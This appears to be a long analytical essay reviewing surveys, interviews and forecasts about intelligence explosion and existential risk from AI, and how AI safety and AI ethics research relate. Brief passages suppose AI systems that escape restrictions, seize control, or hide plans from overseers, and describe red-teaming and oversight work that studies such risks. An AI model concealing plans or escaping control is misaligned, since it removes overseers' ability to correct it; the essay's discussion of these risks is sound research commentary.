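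The UCL team acknowledges that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly, but it reports no comparison with non-respondents. Its sample is broader than that of AI Impacts, which Mitchell criticised for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics. That omission would tilt a survey away from people who do near-term work. Grace and colleagues have better evidence that their respondents are typical of the people they invited, but O'Donovan and colleagues invited a group closer to AI researchers at large.

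The UCL team also makes a narrower claim for its results, which Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes as valuable for showing how people close to the technology perceive its risks, and not for predicting anything. AI Impacts partly agrees, since it calls its forecasts rough estimates. It asks anyway because people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about existential risk, and even an unreliable 5% is enough to refute that.

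### Answers from before the recent advances

Both large surveys are old by the standards of the field. Tech Brew notes that the UCL team asked its questions before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. Grace and colleagues ran their survey when ChatGPT was only about a year old. Their respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able, by 2028, to build a payment website from scratch or fine-tune a language model without help. Less than three years later, AI systems were completing the days-long research tasks that Chan and colleagues describe.

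The earlier rounds give some indication of which answers are likely to have changed since 2023. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. The median answer on the explosion argument didn't change, and neither did the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, which has been 5% since 2016. The forecast dates are therefore probably outdated. The judgement that an explosion is about as likely as not if AI does nearly all the research may have changed less, although progress since 2023 has given people more reason to reconsider it than progress from 2016 to 2023 did.

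A later survey, for an AAAI panel whose report appeared in March 2025, had 475 respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a reason to doubt that larger versions of existing models will be enough, but it is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, since automated researchers might find the new approaches needed. In the same survey, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, a preference both camps would probably share.

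Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain some of the disagreement among researchers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Häggström's point that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to seek resources. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such concepts. This could be because understanding the arguments makes people worried, or equally because people who are already worried read about them. The sample is also too small to show much about the field as a whole.

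Opinion about the speed of AI development may have changed most. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 35% chose slower progress, including 5% who chose much slower, while 39% chose faster progress and 27% chose the current speed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A different sample or a different question could account for much of the apparent shift.

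## What safety specialists, forecasters and laboratory staff say

People who work on AI safety or at frontier laboratories tend to expect an intelligence explosion sooner, and to worry about it more, than AI researchers in general. Greater knowledge, self-interest, or a tendency for people who already hold these views to choose such jobs could each explain the difference.

If insiders know more, their forecasts should be more accurate than outsiders'. If selection explains the gap, insiders should have held their opinions before they took their jobs. If self-interest explains it, they should mainly say things that help their employers. More than one explanation can be true of the same person.

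### Twenty-five interviews about automated research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

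Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 20 called automated research a serious risk and 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so at least 11 did both. One laboratory researcher objected to the "all or nothing" picture in which somebody suddenly gets self-improvement to work, and expected the change to be much more gradual.

The way Field and colleagues recruited interviewees limits what the 20 out of 25 can show. They invited 182 people. Seven of those who agreed had written papers that came up in searches for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight came from workshops at machine learning conferences, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier interviewees. Some of the contacts were made at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety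 researchers and funded the study.

Field and colleagues looked for dissenters, partly by asking interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them. But nearly everyone they reached had worked on a related subject or knew somebody who had. Researchers who thought the idea of an intelligence explosion too silly to discuss were unlikely to give up an hour for an interview about it. So the 20 out of 25 shouldn't be compared with the 3% of AI researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry. Field and colleagues don't claim to have found a consensus.

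Comparisons between groups depend on even fewer people. The sample included seven current and four former employees of frontier laboratories, nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to sort people's positions for the charts. Some totals don't match. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such systems for internal use, but in their results they report half of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question.

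### Why laboratories and universities disagree

Most of the laboratory researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One professor, however, described much of the work as a huge search through the settings used to train a model, and saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does. A PhD student disagreed, arguing that language models can't produce groundbreaking ideas and that nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished coming up with good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. The interviewees' disagreement is therefore partly about how much of AI research depends on exceptional ideas.

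Interviewees explained the gap between the groups in several ways. A former laboratory employee thought that direct experience mattered most, because people inside the companies remembered arguments made two and four years earlier that a slowdown was imminent, and those arguments "just turned out to be false". All the current laboratory staff said that their colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement and that such conversations were welcome at work.

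Academics described a more sceptical culture. The scepticism comes partly from decades of broken promises about AI and partly from professional habit. One professor said that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem, which fits what Toner and colleagues observed outside the frontier developers.

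Laboratory staff who have watched several predictions of a slowdown fail have good reason to distrust the next one. Their experience gives less support to their belief that progress will become ten times faster, because they haven't seen that happen.

The disagreement may also come from selection, since laboratory interviewees said that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier companies. If so, the two groups would disagree even if working at a laboratory never changed anyone's mind. The best test would be to interview the same people before and after they changed jobs, which Field and colleagues didn't do.

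Sceptical interviewees also suspected self-interest, since laboratories depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. That is a good reason to discount public announcements, but it applies less to anonymous interviews, where researchers gain nothing by promoting their laboratory. Even so, people may sincerely come to believe what benefits them. If academics lose standing by taking an intelligence explosion seriously, some of their scepticism may also be self-protective.

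Local culture may matter as much as the type of employer. A professor from China said that people there mostly think an intelligence explosion is impossible or far away, and that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Interviewees from Germany and the United Kingdom described similar scepticism. Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative, but researchers in all these countries can read the same papers, so published evidence alone doesn't explain such differences.

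Interviewees agreed more about what to do. Almost all favoured making companies more open about automated research. They disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers if crossed. A limit precise enough to enforce, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger, while a ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would be hard to define.

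### How safety leaders would divide resources

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk, surveyed the people who planned to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. AI researchers at large gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause a similar outcome within a century. The summit respondents also gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

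Respondents' estimates of the risk ranged from 5% to 95%, partly because they understood the question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

The organisers also asked whether people who work on existential risks should devote more or fewer resources to various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The highest average, +0.78, was for preventing people from using AI to seize lasting power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on this. Making the long-term future better, beyond ensuring survival, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger most closely associated with the field, averaged −0.14.

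Respondents could then name up to three types of work that most needed significantly more resources. They favoured advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Although the group considers catastrophe quite likely, only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14 options.

They may still consider alignment research important, because the question was about changes to existing effort, and someone who thinks alignment deserves the largest share may think it already has it. Respondents who expected AI of this kind by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, in which an increase for one danger requires a cut elsewhere, while others asked for more of everything.

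These answers don't show how safety leaders weigh existential risk against bias or privacy, because the question was only about the resources of people who already work on existential risk. But the leaders' top priority, stopping officials or executives from abusing AI, overlaps with near-term work. It requires courts, auditors and laws that can hold abusers to account, and critics of biased hiring software want those too.

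The strongest criticism of the survey was about who took part. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, recommended memos by prominent members of that group, polled the invitees, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Others pointed out that people who work on AI ethics were unlikely to attend a meeting about existential security.

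An organiser agreed that such a meeting attracts people who take the risk seriously, but thought that many had filled in the survey before reading the memos. This selection effect is still enough to explain most of the gap between 25% and 5%. The recommended reading may also have increased support for work on human takeover. Neither selection nor the reading explains as easily why people who worry about AI wanted slightly less work on misaligned AI.

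### An expert panel on slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a broader group every month. Its panel includes 339 experts, among them computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who introduced the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the experts' forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

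In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, meaning that more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. They answered separately for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The risk estimates below come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The health estimates come from a survey a month later, described in its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

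| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel both thought that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since smaller disasters might prompt protective measures first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. Panellists most often expected this to result from cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure, both of which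 near-term work could address.

The table shows why the speed of progress is a dilemma. Rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by 2100. With 8 billion people alive, that means at least 64 million more expected deaths. Saving 1.15 million people a year from the three diseases would take more than 55 years to offset those deaths, not counting other health benefits. The comparison also doesn't show what a deliberate slowdown would achieve, because experts who imagine a world with slow progress may also imagine other differences, such as less competition between companies.

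It is less clear how likely the panel considers rapid progress. In the first survey, the institute asked panellists to predict what share of them would in 2030 choose each of three scenarios as the best match for reality. On average, they predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. The institute initially presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which critics pointed out was a mistake.

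One expert might be certain that progress will be borderline, so that 23 of every 100 panellists will call it rapid. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will call it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, but they expect very different futures. After the criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

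Critics also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. A co-author of the report replied that panellists who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match. The dispute about reporting does not affect the figures in the table, because they describe what would follow from each scenario, not how likely it is. Combining them into an overall estimate of the risk would require a probability for rapid progress.

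The institute later asked about artificial general intelligence more directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100, and expected this around 2050 if it happened at all. That is 17 years later than the safety leaders' median. Differences in definition probably don't explain the whole gap. The panel's definition is demanding because it requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals, but it excludes physical work, which several safety leaders said had made their own dates later.

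The panel's short-term forecasts provide a rare test of whether outsiders know less. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was only five of 15 problems, but a similar result followed the next spring. The median expert then predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

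These results support the laboratory staff's complaint that outsiders underestimate progress. They are weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, since test scores can rise quickly without AI research speeding up. The experts had changed their minds only a little by spring 2026. Their average forecast of AI's technological importance in 2040 rose in nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture.

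### What laboratory employees signed

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of a "real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

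The statement shows that concern about automated research extends well beyond safety teams, and that many employees will express it publicly. It doesn't show what share of laboratory staff agree, because it doesn't include the number who saw it and declined to sign. The signatories asked for the option of slowing down, so signing doesn't imply that they want to slow down now.

The signatures reveal even less about the signatories' priorities, because people signed for very different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was racing towards an intelligence explosion, which he compared to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Laura Weidinger of Google worried about a "mindless race" without assurances on governance, safety or the public interest. Edward Hughes wanted time to understand how people and AI systems affect society together. Gao's reason is plainly about an explosion, but someone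 who mainly cares about present systems could give either of the other two. Signatories also didn't have to say what they would give up to have better tools for pacing AI.

Self-interest is a poor explanation for the statement as a whole. If governments used these tools to slow development, the signatories' employers would release products later, and employees who own shares could lose money. But a slowdown that applied to everyone would hurt each company much less than stopping alone, and could protect the leading companies from rivals. Employees also risked little by signing a statement that their own executives supported.

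### Individual forecasts in late 2026

Several prominent forecasters changed their minds that autumn. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, had thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

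Progress in mathematics was a major reason. An OpenAI system had just taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. A year earlier, the median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially in solving one, by 2040. The solution came 14 years before that date, although one event can't refute a 60% forecast.

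Patel acknowledges that AI is much better at solving well-defined problems than at asking important new questions. He thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, while AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter. An AI that persistently tries thousands of known ideas in new combinations could therefore be extremely useful to them. The argument is plausible, though scarce computing power would limit how many ideas the AI could test.

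Many readers doubted Patel's forecast of recursive self-improvement. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) replies to one who used AI at work every day and saw no sign of it. Patel said he had himself argued for a year and a half that the models' poor learning abilities made them less productive, and he rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most jobs, so experience in an ordinary office isn't a good test of it.

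The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in the same week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of such a system before 2029.

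The biggest influence on these forecasters was an estimate by METR, an evaluation organisation, of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. Even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large, so these specialists had underestimated progress too. But a model that performs this badly is a weak basis for a precise new date, and the forecasters admit that they published quickly and may have made errors.

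Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had recently joined its board, was similarly alarmed. Speaking for himself in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if nobody slowed down. He wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Such a pause would be costly for OpenAI, so commercial interest is unlikely to be his motive.

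Others who take the danger seriously thought the reaction had gone too far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also complained that people who changed their minds because of METR should have done so months earlier, when the companies described their own progress. He warned that people use "timelines" for very different events, from AI taking over AI research to human decisions no longer mattering. Another blogger, Noah Smith, noticed that almost every discussion of AI safety he heard in San Francisco was about an intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he doubted that this was the right discussion to have.

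Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical than many people outside the laboratories. In a conversation with Kokotajlo for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil doubts that better software alone, with a fixed supply of chips and data, could keep accelerating progress for long. His median date for full automation is 2040. In 2025 he told Patel that AI might be able to fully replace remote workers around 2045, so he seems to have brought his forecast forward, as the others have, but by much less.

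Where these people work doesn't fully explain their forecasts. Erdil works at a frontier laboratory and expects slower progress than Patel, who doesn't work at one. Patel and the AI Futures Project changed their forecasts within months, citing new evidence. Neither selection nor self-interest would lead one to expect such changes. But these forecasters also read and interview one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be.

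Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needs a serious plan either way. The break-even calculation for a funder with 100 researchers supports them. Replacing Kokotajlo's 50% with Erdil's 20% divides the value of preparation by 2.5, but reasonable guesses about how much harm those researchers could prevent differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

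## Whether the two kinds of work compete

A funder with a fixed budget who must assign 100 researchers to one kind of work or the other faces a trade-off. Whether the whole field faces the same trade-off and whether two separate communities do the work, as many people believe, are different empirical questions. Separate communities may not compete if they have different funders, and colleagues who share an office may still compete for the same grant.

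### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for a divide in co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language technology, and AI ethics or security, covering 2020 to 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. Many of these matches were unrelated, so they had a language model discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

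Papers counted as safety if they matched only safety terms, as ethics if they matched only ethics terms, and as mixed if they matched both. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers, and only 609 mixed papers, or 9.5% of the total.

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one group. Safety authors worked with other safety authors 73.5% of the time, and ethics authors worked with other ethics authors 68.2% of the time. These percentages are consistent if the count included only two groups. For every 100 collaborations between a safety author and an ethics author, there would be about 277 among safety authors and 214 among ethics authors, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out authors with a mixed record, who make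 up 51% of the people in the network, or assigned each of them to one side.

The separation is still real. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to subject, only about half of the collaborations would have stayed within a group.

The study's claims about "bridges" are weaker. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that 88.1% of them ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so almost all of the concentration comes from a few prolific authors who connect researchers whatever their subject. Five steps of co-authorship connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance, but they connect even fewer pairs of ethics authors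 (15.0%).

Co-authorship doesn't show what people read, cite or borrow. People also tend to write papers with colleagues from their own laboratory, so any two specialities would look partly separate. The study doesn't include another pair for comparison. Conference proceedings leave out company reports, preprints and forum posts, where a lot of work on far stronger systems appears. The study's categories also don't match the choice between near-term work and preparing for an intelligence explosion. The safety terms include "out-of-distribution" and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), so a paper on helping an image classifier cope with fog could count as safety.

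### How often each field discusses the other

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined what 3,555 papers discuss rather than who wrote them. The ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the safety papers came from an earlier review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The study found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

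They also had a language model grade how far each paper engages with the other field and combines the two, and used the grades to class 95.4% of papers as "disengagement". They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but we can't infer a motive from the grades, and a researcher writing about noisy training data has little reason to discuss hiring discrimination. The remaining 163 papers are more informative. They include 59 classed as "critical bridging", which means seeking joint work without hiding disagreements, and only 32 classed as "radical confrontation", which means trying to discredit the other side.

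Open hostility appears in fewer than one paper in 100, although it may be more common on social media. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, which fits Häggström's observation that most calls for the other camp to be quiet came from the ethics side. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the researchers' grades at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreed more closely after the researchers had read the model's reasons.

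### Researchers who fit neither camp

Bristow and colleagues argue that the two camps are stereotypes. People who work on AI also disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether companies gain from talk of extinction, and their answers don't divide them neatly into two groups. Security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people in poorer countries have concerns of their own. The labels "safety" and "ethics" are also misleading, since unfair police treatment caused by a biased program is a safety problem, and a duty to future generations is an ethical claim.

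Bristow and colleagues find differences between the camps. The deepest is probably about how likely AI is to escape human control, because that affects how urgent the work seems and how much money it deserves. The camps' values differ too. Safety specialists tend to want to protect the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to people who are already disadvantaged. But both groups think technology companies don't take their responsibilities seriously and support many of the same rules.

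Bristow and colleagues didn't count how many researchers fit neither camp, but Roytburg and Miller's figures suggest that there are many. Half of the authors with two or more papers had a mixed record, although a single paper that used a term from each list was enough to count as mixed. If authors had picked their topics at random, 59% of those with exactly two papers would have had a mixed record, and the share would be higher for those with more. The actual share is lower, so authors do specialise, but a large share of them still work on both sides.

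Much safety research also has no obvious connection to extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. Their search terms included "robust", which made this result more likely. But *Whose Safety?* (2026) also reports a move towards practical work. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of safety research, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Over the same period, work on robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%, as chat products spread. Fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers. Shares are unstable in years with few papers, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

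### Three shared techniques

Someone auditing a product for bias and someone preparing for superintelligence may use the same method on the same model, but they need different things from it.

**Interpretability** is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. When a hiring program rejects an applicant, interpretability can show what counted against them and what they could change. With a much stronger system, researchers hope to read the model's internals well enough to detect a plan that its written answers conceal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that ethics and safety researchers both use autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activity as a set of features. Ethics researchers have used them to look for bias, and safety researchers to look for recognisable concepts.

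The aims differ in who has to understand the result and how reliable it has to be. An applicant needs an explanation in plain language. Engineers can accept a very technical one, but it has to remain correct even if the model would benefit from misleading them. Existing methods can fail even when the model isn't misleading anyone. In one study that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite, a tool meant to detect whether a model treated a sentence as true might only have detected whether the sentence contained a negation. An auditor with other evidence could probably catch that mistake, but it would be far more serious if the tool were the only evidence that a superhuman system was honest.

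**Oversight of outputs** includes the human ratings that developers use in training and the filters that check a model's answers. In a product, it can prevent insults and dangerous advice, but somebody has to decide whose standards apply. Some methods for reducing toxic language have made models biased against marginalised groups. People may be unable to judge the answers of much stronger systems without help, so researchers work on "scalable oversight", such as using AI to help people check those answers.

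Critics want a named person who can overturn a deployed product's bad decisions and answer for them, even weeks later. A later appeal would be useless for a system that might seize control, because overseers have to stop the action before it becomes irreversible.

**Testing before release** often includes "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They might check whether a product treats groups of users differently or gives dangerous advice. With a much stronger system, they would check whether it could escape its restrictions, conduct AI research unaided or help someone build a weapon. Testers usually measure bias by estimating a difference across many ordinary cases, but they test for catastrophic abilities by looking for the worst thing the model can do.

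The two kinds of work also call for testing at different times. Ibrahim and colleagues, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, argue that evaluations of a model "cannot measure its impact on human perception and behavior". That is a reason to keep testing a product after its release. Someone worried about automated AI research has reason to test earlier, because companies use new models internally first and a test just before release may come too late.

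*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that a technique contributes to existential safety if it also works on more powerful systems, but may create "a false sense of security" if it doesn't. In the break-even calculation, techniques that work on both current and more powerful systems increase c, the share of the future loss that present work would avert. A false sense of security could make c negative.

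The two kinds of work may also help each other even when they don't share a technique. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing those harms now would also reduce those risks. The paper proposes mechanisms for this effect but doesn't estimate its size.

### Proposals to bring the two groups together

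Roytburg and Miller want conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. They also propose shared benchmarks, such as one that tests whether a model can both resist jailbreaking and treat groups fairly. Bristow and colleagues suggest that governments put both concerns under one institution, with a team for each. They also encourage people to say publicly when they agree with the other side and to test disputed claims with data.

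Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest several joint research projects, including one on how safeguards interfere with one another. The toxicity filters that disadvantage some groups are one example. Another comes from a mathematical proof that making a learning system both robust and private is harder than achieving either property alone. The project on interference seems the most promising, because a developer has to put all the safeguards into one product and neither field can study the conflict by itself.

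Compulsory co-authorship is less convincing. It could produce more of what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "compartmentalized coexistence", in which researchers mention the other field's concerns alongside their own but don't engage with them. They found 72 such papers, more than the 59 that did critical bridging. None of the 59 dealt with robustness to attacks, compared with about 20% of the 72. Joint work so far is mostly about values and governance, and has yet to address the technical questions that the two fields share.

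No one has shown that these proposals would work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that bridging can dilute useful disagreement. Separation may waste effort when two groups each solve the same problem, but it doesn't by itself mean that one group takes anything from the other.

### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) provides the best experimental evidence on the distraction argument. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the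 style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the many hypotheses tested.

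| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The existential headlines made people take existential risks more seriously, as one would expect. If they had also distracted people, the other rows should be negative, but most are slightly positive. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which only just missed statistical significance after the correction. The June experiment didn't reproduce this fall, and it used a better measure because participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The reported figures imply a 95% interval for June of roughly −0.2 to +0.4,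 which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as May's.

Participants in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and the immediate harms as more likely. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when messages emphasise nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Campaigners who mainly fear superintelligence therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

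Commentators interpret Hoes and Gilardi's result differently. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" take attention away from present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas.

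The review's reading is right. Participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, but a foundation's budget is limited. A legislator with one free afternoon may have to choose between a hearing on deepfakes and one on superintelligence, even if both worry her. The experiments also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, and years of repeated coverage could have a different effect.

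### News coverage and legislation over time

Studies of news coverage don't show that coverage of extinction reduces coverage of other subjects. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), coverage focused more on danger after ChatGPT's release, and journalists more often mentioned "AI risks" without explaining which ones, so a reader could take the phrase to mean fraud or extinction. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that news articles emphasize tangible harms to society, including misuse and misinformation, more than research papers do. But neither study measures whether more coverage of one danger reduced coverage of another.

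US lawmakers became much more active on present harms in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the statement on AI risk. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191, an increase of 440%, and 14 became law. These included laws on AI in policing and deepfakes in political advertising.

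These figures are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the distraction argument, in which fear of extinction stops legislators from dealing with anything else. They don't rule out a weaker version, because ChatGPT probably increased interest in every AI subject at once, and legislators might have done even more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

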